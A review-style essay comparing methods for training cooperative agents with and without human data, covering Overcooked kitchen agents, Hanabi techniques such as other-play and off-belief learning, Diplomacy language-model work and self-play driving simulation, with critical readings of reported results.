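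Recent Diplomacy research has turned to language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software for testing any language model in the full game and compares 16 of them. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to choose moves, and *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how people and models negotiate. Excellent results from such models could show that an agent can learn enough about alliances from general text to work with people, without a large archive of recorded games. But they wouldn't show that self-play can do without human data, because the text used in pretraining is itself human data.

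It is also unclear how many human games a Diplomacy agent needs, because the main comparisons varied how agents used the games but not how many they had. A few observations were enough in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, and Cornelisse and colleagues anchored a driving agent with 30 minutes of human data. Diplomacy has many more conventions to learn, but an anchor used only to choose between good moves might need far fewer than 125,000 games.

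## Do simulated partners behave like people?

When training uses no human data, the final agent learns to cooperate with the simulated partners in its pool. It will cooperate with a person only if some of those partners are similar enough to that person for the same responses to work. Nobody has tested whether a varied pool contains such partners in Diplomacy, but several groups have studied the question in the kitchen game.

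A simulated partner can be useful for practice without behaving exactly like a person. One cook may fetch onions from the left and another from the right, but if the best response to both is to stand by with a dish, an agent that practises with one can do well with the other. Even a partner that resembles no one can help. If it leaves onions in odd places, the agent practises in situations that people also create, and Gessler and colleagues found that unfamiliar situations cause much of the failure in the standard kitchens. A high score with people is therefore only indirect evidence that the agent's practice partners behaved like people.

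Zhang and colleagues have some direct evidence. Their agent had played only with self-play cooks at various stages of training, and its network had learned to predict the kitchen's next state. When it worked with people, it predicted their next movement better than chance. The predictions were more accurate for people who scored higher, and the people whom a classifier grouped with the fully trained cooks reported the most experience with the game. Self-play cooks therefore seem to behave somewhat like people, especially skilled ones. But beating chance is weak evidence of this, because some movements are easy to predict in this game. Anyone holding an onion, for example, is probably taking it to a pot.

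### A space of cooking styles

FCP's pool is a list of individual cooks. Liang and colleagues argue that as a task becomes more complex, the number of possible strategies grows too quickly for such a list to cover. Their method, GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation), learns a continuous space of styles from recorded games and draws new partners from it. The games can come from people or from simulated cooks.

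An ordinary clone of human play reproduces the differences between people badly. Suppose half of all people always turn left at a certain corner and the other half always turn right. A clone that sees only the current situation will choose left or right at random on each visit, with equal odds, so it will turn the same way five times in a row only one time in 16. None of these people plays like that, and an agent that practises with the clone never meets a consistent habit it could learn to recognise.

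GAMMA deals with this by using a *variational autoencoder*, which consists of two networks. The *encoder* reads a recorded game and estimates a player's style as a list of 16 numbers, z. Its estimate is a probability distribution, q(z | game). The *decoder* takes z and the play so far, and gives the probability p of each possible next action. The networks train together to maximise

Σ log p(aₜ | z, play so far) − β × D(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I)),

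averaged over the recorded games and over values of z drawn from q. (The published formula has a plus sign before β, apparently a misprint.) The first term is high when the decoder gives a high probability to the action aₜ that the player really took at each step t. In the second term, D is the KL divergence, which also appears in the Diplomacy agents' anchored search, and N(0, I) is a standard bell curve for each of the 16 numbers. This term keeps the styles packed together around zero, so that a z drawn at random from the bell curve probably produces a sensible cook. The weight β sets how strongly it does so.

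Given the right z, the decoder can imitate a cook who always turns left or one who always turns right. Values of z in between can produce styles that no recorded player used.

At the start of each practice game, GAMMA draws a new z and uses the decoder as the partner. Reinforcement learning trains the final agent to maximise the average of J(π, μ_z), where μ_z is the decoder's policy for style z. FCP's final stage is the same except for the source of the partners.

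GAMMA can also use a small amount of human data. Liang and colleagues first train the two networks on 100,000 games between simulated cooks. They then run their human recordings through the encoder, compute the average style z̄, and draw practice partners from N(z̄, I), a bell curve of the same width centred on z̄. They also train the decoder a little further on the human games. They had 15 recordings for Counter Circuit from the 2019 study and collected 38 shorter ones for a new kitchen.

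A single average could be misleading if people fall into distinct groups, because z̄ might represent a style between them that nobody uses. Too little data can also hurt performance. In an earlier round of tests with people, a version that also retrained the encoder scored 92 in Counter Circuit but only 34 in the new kitchen, where the standard version scored 104. Liang and colleagues think the lower-scoring version overfitted the few recordings they had.

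### GAMMA's test with people

Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people to play one-minute games with nine kinds of agent in random order. The games were set in Counter Circuit and the team's new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup. A wrong ingredient can ruin the dish, so the agent has to work out which soup the person is making.

| Agent | Human recordings in training | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
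|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA, trained on FCP's cooks | No | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | No | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| GAMMA, trained on CoMeDi's cooks | No | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA, trained on MEP's cooks | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| BCP | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA, trained on human games only | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Human-adapted GAMMA, trained on MEP's cooks and human games | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

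BCP scored more than twice as much as FCP in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues found. But FCP had a smaller pool of partners and less training here than in the original study. Its pool contained 8 cooks instead of 32, at three levels of skill, and the final agent trained for 100 million steps instead of a billion. The agents that used human data trained for 150 million steps. In Strouse and colleagues' tests with a proxy, a pool of 4 cooks led to about four-fifths as many deliveries as a pool of 32, so the smaller pool probably doesn't explain the whole reversal.

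The other methods' results don't consistently favour human data either. MEP, which uses no human data, beat BCP by 23 points in Counter Circuit but lost to it by 21 in Multi-strategy Counter, where knowing what people tend to cook should matter more. GAMMA trained on MEP's cooks, also without human data, scored well above BCP in Counter Circuit and about level with it in Multi-strategy Counter.

Comparing the two versions of GAMMA trained on MEP's cooks best shows what the recordings added. Human data raised the score from 81.1 to 91.1 in Counter Circuit and from 88.3 to 93.1 in Multi-strategy Counter. These gains are about 2.8 and 1.2 times their standard errors, and the human-adapted agent's longer training may account for part of them. In Multi-strategy Counter, replacing MEP's list of cooks with generated partners raised the score by 24 points without any recordings. On this evidence,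 human data helps somewhat, but the quality of the simulated partners can matter more.

Liang and colleagues write that human-adapted GAMMA beat the strongest competing methods by 60% and 43%. But in their table of scores, it leads MEP by 20% in Counter Circuit and BCP by 9% in Multi-strategy Counter, and the second lead isn't statistically significant (p = .426). Some of their other p-values are hard to believe. For the lead over FCP in Counter Circuit, they report about 10⁻¹¹³, far smaller than 80 people with one score each could plausibly produce. They probably counted repeated measurements of the same person as independent, which would make every difference look more certain than it is.

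GAMMA also depends on the games it learns from. CoMeDi's cooks never made tomato soup, so the partners generated from their games didn't either, and the agent trained with them scored only 34.7 in the new kitchen. In Sheng and Paleja's study, participants scored lower with GAMMA than with MEP in the Pipeline kitchen.

### Partners with their own preferences

Every cook in FCP's pool was trained to earn the game's reward, even if the early checkpoints are still bad at it, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where onion and tomato soup are worth the same but the tomatoes are further away. All the cooks in the paper's FCP pool made only onion soup. When someone starts a tomato soup, the agent trained with these cooks adds onions to it,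 and the mixed soup earns nothing.

Their solution, *hidden-utility self-play* (HSP), trains cooks in pairs. One receives the game's reward, and the other receives a hidden reward that its partner can't see:

R = Σ wₖ × φₖ,

where φₖ records whether event k happened on this step, such as someone putting an onion in a pot, and wₖ is how much the second cook likes or dislikes that event. Soup deliveries may or may not count towards its reward as well. A cook with a weight of +10 for putting onions in pots and −10 for delivering soup will keep the pots full and leave the serving to its partner.

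Yu and colleagues train 36 of these biased cooks with random weights and keep the 18 that differ most in how often each event happens. They add 18 MEP cooks, and the final agent practises with this combined group of 36.

They also prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would lead a cook to play that way, so hidden rewards can in principle represent any person who doesn't adapt to their partner. But the proof builds the reward from how the person plays, so it doesn't help a designer who doesn't already know how people play. The proof also allows any reward, while the method samples from a short list.

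The proof includes a bound on how much a mismatch can cost. If a simulated partner's action probabilities never differ from a person's by more than δ, an agent's scores with the two differ by at most

2δR_max / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest reward in one step and a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value. With R_max = 20, γ = 0.99 and a mismatch of just one percentage point, the bound is 4,000 points. No agent could earn more than 2,000 in total on this scale, so the bound is useless unless the partner is almost a perfect copy. Whether a rougher likeness is enough is a matter for experiments.

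Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five Overcooked kitchens. Over 90% of them had never played the game. The volunteers first tried out four agents freely and ranked them by how helpful they were. They then played 24 games for the highest score they could get. The agents paused for seven steps before each move, because people in earlier trials had disliked partners that moved much faster than they did.

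Participants strongly preferred HSP to the other agents in four of the five kitchens, and preferred MEP in Coordination Ring. All the agents scored about the same in the two simpler kitchens. In Counter Circuit, HSP averaged about 155 points and MEP, the next best, about 134, a difference of one soup per game. In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots and three recipes, HSP averaged 383 and the others at most 324. The other agents mostly ignored the middle pot, even when the person tried to use it.

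The results in Distant Tomato are closest to the original argument. With people who preferred onions, HSP scored 340 and FCP 344. But HSP was the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a pot someone had started with tomatoes, which it did about 1.4 times per game. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, HSP scored 278 and the other agents no more than 23.

Yu and colleagues chose which preferences the biased cooks could have. For the three standard kitchens they used, they listed six items with two or three possible weights each, which allows 216 combinations. In Distant Tomato, the weight for picking up a tomato is 0, 10 or 20, while the weight for picking up an onion is −5, 0 or 5. The biased cooks can therefore like picking up tomatoes but never dislike it, in a kitchen designed to test whether an agent can work with people who prefer tomatoes. The final agents, including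 those trained by the other methods, also earned bonus points for fetching a tomato when a pot contained only tomatoes.

HSP therefore relies on human knowledge added by hand, although it uses no recordings. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it requires knowledge of the task. The designer has to list the events that people might care about but, because the weights are random, doesn't need recordings to learn how much they care. HSP can't produce a preference that nobody thought to list. In the household where everyone washes the pan before using it, HSP won't produce a cook who likes washing pans unless pan-washing is on the list. Yu and colleagues suggest taking the range of weights from human data in future, which would combine the two approaches.

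### How well proxies stand in for people

Yu and colleagues also checked whether cloned human proxies play like the people they imitate. For each recorded game, they calculated one player's share of the onions put in pots and of the soups delivered. The way people divided the work varied widely from game to game, while the clones' games covered only a small part of that range.

This affected their results. With the clones, HSP and MEP scored about the same in Counter Circuit (107 and 110), so testing with clones alone would not have revealed the extra soup per game that HSP delivered with people. The clones that Zhang and colleagues used for testing also learned from only five recorded games in most kitchens and three in Forced Coordination, too few to show much of how people differ.

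Agents also have an advantage with a proxy if they trained with something like it. With a cloned proxy in Counter Circuit, BCP ended up about level with human-adapted GAMMA, but with people it scored 54 to GAMMA's 91. Liang and colleagues attribute this to BCP learning to exploit the clone, and they didn't use the proxy to judge methods that train on human data.

The same problem arises with other kinds of test partner. Knott and colleagues measured agents' average reward with 20 simulated partners, half clones and half hand-built models of people. The agent that had practised with an equal mixture of clones and hand-built models earned the highest average reward, probably because its practice partners matched the test partners. But in their tests of specific situations, it did only about as well as an agent that had practised with clones alone.

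*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) uses a different kind of proxy, whose settings earlier researchers had adjusted until its behaviour fitted human data. This proxy may avoid a clone's strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but it can vary only in the ways its settings allow.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, propose to replace human proxies with a set of test partners that anyone can generate. They reward each partner for the game's score and for a few randomly chosen events, and train a best response to it. They then select partners whose best responses differ, since two partners that call for the same response test the same skill. To measure the difference, they describe each best response by how often each event happens and take the determinant of the table of similarities between them. For two partners, with the descriptions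 scaled to length 1 and a similarity of s, this is

1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s².

It is 0 if the best responses are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

They also compare an agent's score with the score of the best response to the same partner. Suppose an agent scores 40 with a clumsy partner and 120 with a skilled one, and the best responses score 50 and 200. The agent's average score, 80, depends mostly on the skilled partner, but the agent achieved 80% of the best response's score with the clumsy partner and only 60% with the skilled one. Using these percentages largely removes the effect of the partner's own ability.

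Wang and colleagues report that their toolkit's results agree with those of their own tests with people. But they object to testing an agent with partners made in the same way as its training partners, and their toolkit's partners are made in almost the same way as HSP's training partners. An HSP agent would therefore meet familiar types of partner in this test, much as BCP does when tested with a clone. The designer also chooses the list of events again, so the test can't reveal a human habit that the list leaves out.

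### What tests with people can miss

Testing with real people avoids these problems, but people learn during the study. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, scores rose from one game to the next, and about half the participants described themselves as new to Overcooked. Randomising the order of the agents stops this learning from favouring any one of them, but a person who has just spent a minute working around an agent that doesn't adapt may play differently with the next one.

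People also compensate for an agent's faults. If it refuses to help with tomato soup, they can switch to onion soup, and the score will hardly reflect the problem. Yu and colleagues added the period of free play because participants who are only trying to score highly may adapt to the agent.

A study's design affects which human behaviour it measures. Carroll and colleagues removed many games in which people seemed to be testing the agent's limits, while Yu and colleagues encouraged participants to explore. An agent in someone's home would probably meet both people who test its limits and people who don't, so neither study covers the full range of behaviour.

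Participants' ratings don't always follow the scores. People rated CoMeDi's coordination highly in Counter Circuit, although it scored 57 to MEP's 76. In Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA trained on human games got higher ratings than BCP, although it scored 8 points lower. An agent that works alone can score well while being a poor partner. One participant complained that a BCP agent "did everything by himself" and ignored the onions left out for it.

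Counting particular events can help explain such differences. Yu and colleagues counted how often agents and people passed onions across the counter, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports the number of collisions per delivery. These counts are less subjective than ratings and give more information about coordination than the score does, though researchers still have to decide which events matter.

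Studies with people are also limited by the number of games. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) had 40 people play six rounds each, every round with a different type of agent, which gives 40 games per type. An agent that fails badly in one game out of a hundred has about a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of playing 40 games without such a failure. Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness by having people play with their agents, but people differed so much that the study would have needed a huge number of participants, so they wrote their tests of specific situations. Researchers can repeat a test as often as they like, such as one that puts the agent next to a partner who has stopped moving, but they can only test situations they have thought of in advance.

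## Can human conventions be worked out without observing people?

An agent wouldn't need practice partners that follow human conventions if it could work out from the task alone what a sensible stranger would do. Whether it can do this depends on where the convention comes from.

Some solutions follow from the structure of the task. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Swerving works only if both robots follow the same convention, but slowing down doesn't require one, so a designer could recommend it without observing how people drive.

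The side of the road people drive on is an accident of history. Traffic would flow just as well if every road were replaced by its mirror image, so a self-driving car cannot work out by reasoning about roads alone that the British drive on the left and the French on the right. It could learn which side to use by looking briefly at a busy street.

Many human conventions fall between these cases. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling called such answers *focal points*: options that stand out to both people, and that each expects the other to notice. His respondents could coordinate without observing each other, but they needed to know a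 lot about the city. They also lived around New Haven, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central. A machine given only the list of possible places and the reward for meeting would have no basis for choosing the station over the others.

Hu and colleagues exclude focal points of this kind from their strict definition of zero-shot coordination, which assumes that the names of the options carry no shared meaning. Researchers working on that problem look for general principles that would lead independent designers, and perhaps people, to the same solution. Their approach can replace human data only to the extent that human conventions follow from such principles.

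### The lever game and other-play

Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play always settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its own copy. Two agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, so they average about 0.11. They would get 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever.

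A larger pool of self-play partners doesn't help either. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the partners would be spread over the nine higher-reward levers, so the best response to the pool is to choose among those nine at random, which also gives an average reward of 1/9. FCP agents can do well by watching and following a partner, but this game ends after one choice.

Hu and colleagues' solution is *other-play*. It uses the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of renaming its parts that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. If φ is a symmetry and φ(π) is the policy π with its labels renamed, other-play maximises

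J_OP(π) = average of J(π, φ(π)) over all symmetries φ.

In the lever game, the symmetries are the reorderings of the nine levers that give a reward of 1. An agent that always pulls lever 3 therefore practises with a partner equally likely to pull any of the nine, and earns 1/9 on average. Renaming doesn't change the tenth lever, because no other lever is equivalent to it, so an agent that always pulls it earns 0.9. In practice, each player sees its own random renaming in every training game, and the agents are trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

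Other-play finds the right answer when two designers both use it. People may behave differently, because real levers stand in a row and people can choose the leftmost. Suppose 60% of people pull the leftmost lever, which is worth 1 point if both players pull it, and 30% pull the lever worth 0.9. An agent trained on recordings of people would pull the leftmost lever and average 0.6 points, while an other-play agent would pull the 0.9 lever and average 0.27.

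### Secret codes in Hanabi

Most research on this problem uses the card game Hanabi, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed as a test for AI. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to build five piles, one for each colour, that run from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in a partner's hand. Discarding a card returns a token. The team loses a life when someone plays a card that doesn't come next on its pile, and a team that loses three lives normally scores 0. Otherwise, it scores one point for each card on the piles, up to 25.

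Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. Agents trained by self-play do this very efficiently, but their codes are arbitrary. Hu and colleagues examined a pair of separately trained agents in which one used a hint of the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card" and the other took it to mean "play your second card".

Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 5! = 120 ways of reordering them. If an agent uses "blue" as a code, a partner with shuffled colours will see the intended colour only one time in five, so the code isn't worth learning. The numbers can't be reordered this way, because every pile has to start with a 1.

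Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method and paired them with each other, a test called cross-play. Self-play agents scored 24.0 with their own copies but 2.5 in cross-play. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.3. Self-play agents that were also trained to predict which of their own cards were playable scored 17.7, probably because this training encouraged them to rely on what they knew about their cards. Combining it with other-play raised the score to 22.1.

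Shuffling the colours doesn't remove some arbitrary codes. One of the other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are renamed. Signalling with numbers instead of colours is another arbitrary choice. In a later study, other-play agents scored 22.8 when paired with an agent that had learned to signal with numbers, but only 4.1 with one that had learned to signal with colours.

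Treutlein and colleagues show that the problem lies in the method itself. In their simplest example, two players choose between two identical levers twice. They gain a point each time they match and lose one each time they don't, and they see each other's first choice before making the second. In the first round, they can only guess. If they match, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they guess again. Both plans have an expected score of 0.5, and other-play doesn't favor either. But if one player plans to repeat and the other plans to switch, they fail in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and their expected score is −0.5.

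In experiments, separate runs of other-play learned the two plans about equally often. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this could also explain much of other-play's gap in Hanabi, where the plain version scores over eight points lower in cross-play than with its own copies.

Their remedy is to train several policies and choose between them with a ranking that every designer uses, such as the output of a neural network with the same random starting weights. They prove that this solves the formal problem, but they consider it unsatisfactory because designers who agree on an arbitrary ranking have agreed on a convention in advance. A natural preference for simplicity would favour repeating what had just worked. Most people would probably do the same, but that guess needs checking against how people behave.

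Other-play also needs a list of the game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that these are computationally hard to find. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a way to learn them, including some that are more than simple renamings.

### Taking hints literally

Off-belief learning (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) avoids secret codes by training an agent to interpret each past move as if its partner had chosen it at random, while expecting sensible play from then on.

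Suppose 30% of the green cards a player might be holding are playable. If the player knows that its partner hints only at playable cards, the hint "green" means the card is certainly playable. If the partner gives hints at random, the chance stays at 30%, and the player has learned only that the card is green. An off-belief agent reads the hint as if it were given at random. It still gives useful hints, because it expects its partner to make good use of the facts they reveal.

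The method uses two policies. A fixed policy π₀, which chooses moves at random, determines what the agent infers about its hidden cards h. A learned policy π₁ determines how everyone will play from now on. The agent looks for the action a with the highest value of

average of [reward for a + future reward if everyone follows π₁], with h drawn from P(h | observations, past moves made by π₀).

During training, a separate network draws a new possible hand for the agent, consistent with the literal information, and the algorithm simulates the next moves with that hand. A secret code would have referred to the agent's real cards, so following it doesn't help the agent play the new hand.

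Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ leads to only one π₁, apart from errors in training, so separate designers should arrive at the same policy. In their example game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. Self-play agents use the light as a code, but it means "cat" for about half of them and "dog" for the rest. Each scores 10 with a copy of itself but averages about 0 with other self-play agents. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and score 5 with any other off-belief agent.

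This literal policy is level 1. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them. Since level 1 agents share useful facts, it treats a hint as evidence that a card is worth playing. If level 1 agents hint at playable green cards twice as often as at other green cards, the chance that the card in the earlier example is playable rises from 30% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46%. Each further level builds on the one below, so the agents add conventions in a fixed order.

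| Agent | With its own copy | In cross-play | With a clone of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Other-play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 13.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 16.0 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.8 |

Level 1 agents score about three points lower with their own copies because they take hints literally, but they do much better than other-play agents when paired with the clone. Most of the further improvement with the clone comes at level 2. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) report something similar for real players in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*. They calculated how often a play should fail given the hints and the visible cards, and treated any extra success as a sign of conventions. On the conventions that people and off-belief agents share,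 people did no better than level 2. This suggests that people get some of their Hanabi conventions from a step or two of reasoning that a machine can reproduce.

But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that off-belief learning doesn't reproduce the way people discard, which partners can easily predict, or create new conventions with a partner during a game, as people often do. Its guarantee applies only when players take turns. If two drivers choose a side of the road at the same moment, neither has a past move to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. The designers can get a single answer by putting the choices in an artificial order, but the answer may depend on that order.

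### Tests with people

Hu and colleagues tested other-play with 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.8 points with the other-play agent and 9.2 with the self-play agent, counting points earned before a team lost all three lives. Other-play did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons with the same deck and worse in three (p = .004). The self-play agent had averaged 21.0 points with separately trained agents of the same design, so that score was a poor predictor of how it would play with people.

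*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) made a more demanding comparison, between an other-play agent and SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules that include common human conventions. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. Scores did not differ significantly (p = .709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and teamwork. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, participants found the other-play agent unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked it even when the team scored well.

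SmartBot didn't learn from recordings, but its programmer knew how people play, so people may like it because it follows familiar conventions. They may also like it simply because its rules are fixed. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 241 people, included off-belief agents and found that the team's score only weakly predicted which agents people liked. The study had to leave out agents that imitate people because the models weren't public, so it can't show whether learning from recordings makes an agent more popular.

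Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested two agents that did use recordings, about 240,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. One was an ordinary BCP agent. To build the other, piKL3, they used the anchored search known from Diplomacy to turn the clone into stronger partners at several skill levels. They then trained a best response to these partners that stayed close to human play, and let it search ahead before each move. Each of 56 people played one game with each agent and one with a human expert, without knowing which partner was which.

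| Person's own estimate of their skill | With a human expert | With BCP | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (17 people) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Expert (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| Everyone, including two newcomers | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperforms human experts as a partner for strangers, but the evidence is weak, because its overall lead of 2.6 points is only about 1.4 standard errors if the games count as independent. Pairs of experts averaged 23.1 without having agreed on anything beforehand. The researchers attribute this to a few well-known sets of conventions that expert players have settled on and discuss online. Observing people reveals a group's conventions only if the recordings come from that group, and the 240,000 recordings contained few examples of these experts' play because they mostly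 play on other websites.

In a second test, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.2 with piKL3 and 21.2 with BCP (p = .097). The study didn't include an agent trained without human data.

Developers can also tell people which convention an agent uses. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023), a written instruction steered agents towards one of two common Hanabi strategies, and people coordinated with them much better when they knew the instruction.

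### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) compared agents trained with and without human data on the same test. The researchers collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, all played with the "H-group" conventions, a large set of strategies that players have written down and can combine freely.

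They built four human proxies from these recordings, two for each team size. They first cloned the players with a network that remembers earlier moves, then improved the clones through self-play with a penalty for departing from the cloned policy. The self-play step mattered most with three players, where the original clones scored zero in 66% to 76% of games with their own copies. The finished proxies did so in fewer than 1% of games.

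The researchers then checked that the proxies still played like people. The two-player proxies predicted the human move in held-out games 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points less often than the clones. They gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information on the cards they played. The proxies also cooperated well with the original clones in most games, though some games ended with a score of zero. The researchers haven't tested the proxies with real people.

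Entrants to the challenge may train on 3,079 released games, about 2% of the collection. Of these, 1,858 have two players and 1,221 have three. The proxies stay on the researchers' server, so nobody can train an agent against them. Each entry plays 1,000 games with them. The table shows the first entries' average scores, with two reference rows for methods that used all the recordings.

| Agent | Human data | Two players | Three players |
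|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| BCP | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| FCP | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Self-play anchored to a clone | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the H-group conventions | General text | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General text | 5.4 | 14.4 |
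| The clone alone | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| *Reference: BCP* | All games | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| *Reference: the proxies together* | All games | 22.8 | 20.9 |

DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, played only 100 games. The researchers had no trained off-belief agent for three players, so they could compare off-belief learning with human data only in two-player games.

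Off-belief learning came first in those games without any recordings of people, although the proxies follow conventions that a human community developed over years. It also predicted people's moves fairly well. It typically gave a probability of about 26% to the move the person made, compared with 42% for the clone and 0.002% for BCP (scores of 1.33, 0.86 and 10.82, where lower is better). BCP cooperated well with the proxies while playing very differently from people, which its training allows.

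This is good evidence that some human conventions can be worked out without observing people, but it doesn't support every method that avoids human data. FCP practised with 144 frozen partners, taken from 36 training runs saved at four stages each, and still scored seven points less than off-belief learning. The researchers trained FCP only once, so another run might have done better. Even so, the result fits Strouse and colleagues' concern about how large a pool of partners a complex game would need. Other-play's median score was 19, much higher than its average of 13.9, because it usually coordinated well but lost all its points in many games.

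The case for human data seems stronger when there is more of it. BCP scored 19.4 with the released games and 22.6 with the whole collection, enough to overtake off-belief learning. Part of that gain may come from how BCP was tested, because its practice partner and the test proxies learned from the same recordings. However, BCP's network in the main comparison had no memory of earlier moves, while the off-belief agent's did, so the two-player ranking may understate how much an agent can learn from 1,858 games. With three players, using the whole collection raised BCP's score by seven points and put it well ahead of every other entry.

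Combining self-play with human data gave mixed results. Anchored self-play did worse than BCP with two players and better with three. Its anchor was a clone that averaged only 2.1 or 3.3 points with the proxies, which were made by the same general method but from all the recordings. An anchor learned from too few games may pull an agent towards poor play as much as towards human conventions. None of these first entries combined off-belief learning with the released games. Doing so could have shown how much a small sample of human play adds once an agent has worked out what it can from the rules.

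## How much human data self-play needs in driving

Drivers, like Diplomacy players, have their own goals but depend on shared conventions. They have to use the expected side of the road, leave a normal gap and give way when others expect it. Driving is also unusually well recorded. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) puts the available datasets at tens of thousands of hours in total, whereas most of the kitchen experiments had a few dozen games. Researchers can therefore train one agent with no recordings, another with ten minutes and a third with thousands of times that amount, and compare the results.

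### Gigaflow

The strongest result without recordings of human driving comes from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow that runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One small network controls all of them. In under ten days on a single eight-GPU machine, the agents drove 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving. They practised on eight synthetic maps. The simulator randomly stretched and mirrored these maps and picked random starting points and destinations for the agents.

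The researchers then tested the agent on three standard benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best specialised system on each. In one, Waymax, it collided in 187 of 44,097 short scenes taken from real traffic. The researchers examined every collision and judged that five were both avoidable and the agent's fault.

The description of these as tests among human drivers is slightly overstated. In both benchmarks based on recorded traffic, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars. It makes a car speed up to a preferred speed and brake when something is close ahead. In Waymax, these cars followed paths that people had driven, but the formula set their speed. The agent therefore met realistic roads and traffic layouts, but not human decisions about when to go and when to wait.

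Gigaflow's best-known result is 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. This is a self-play score, because every other driver in that test was a copy of the agent, with settings that put safety first. As with the kitchen and Hanabi agents, such scores predict little about how well an agent will do with unfamiliar partners.

### Is a detailed reward human knowledge in another form?

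Gigaflow's reward has nine terms. Agents gain points for reaching goals, making progress and keeping to their lane. They lose points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light and taking too long. Each agent gets its own random weights for most of the nine terms, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Agents can't see each other's weights. The random weights turn copies of one network into a varied set of partners. This approach is close to Yu and colleagues' method of giving practice cooks hidden preferences.

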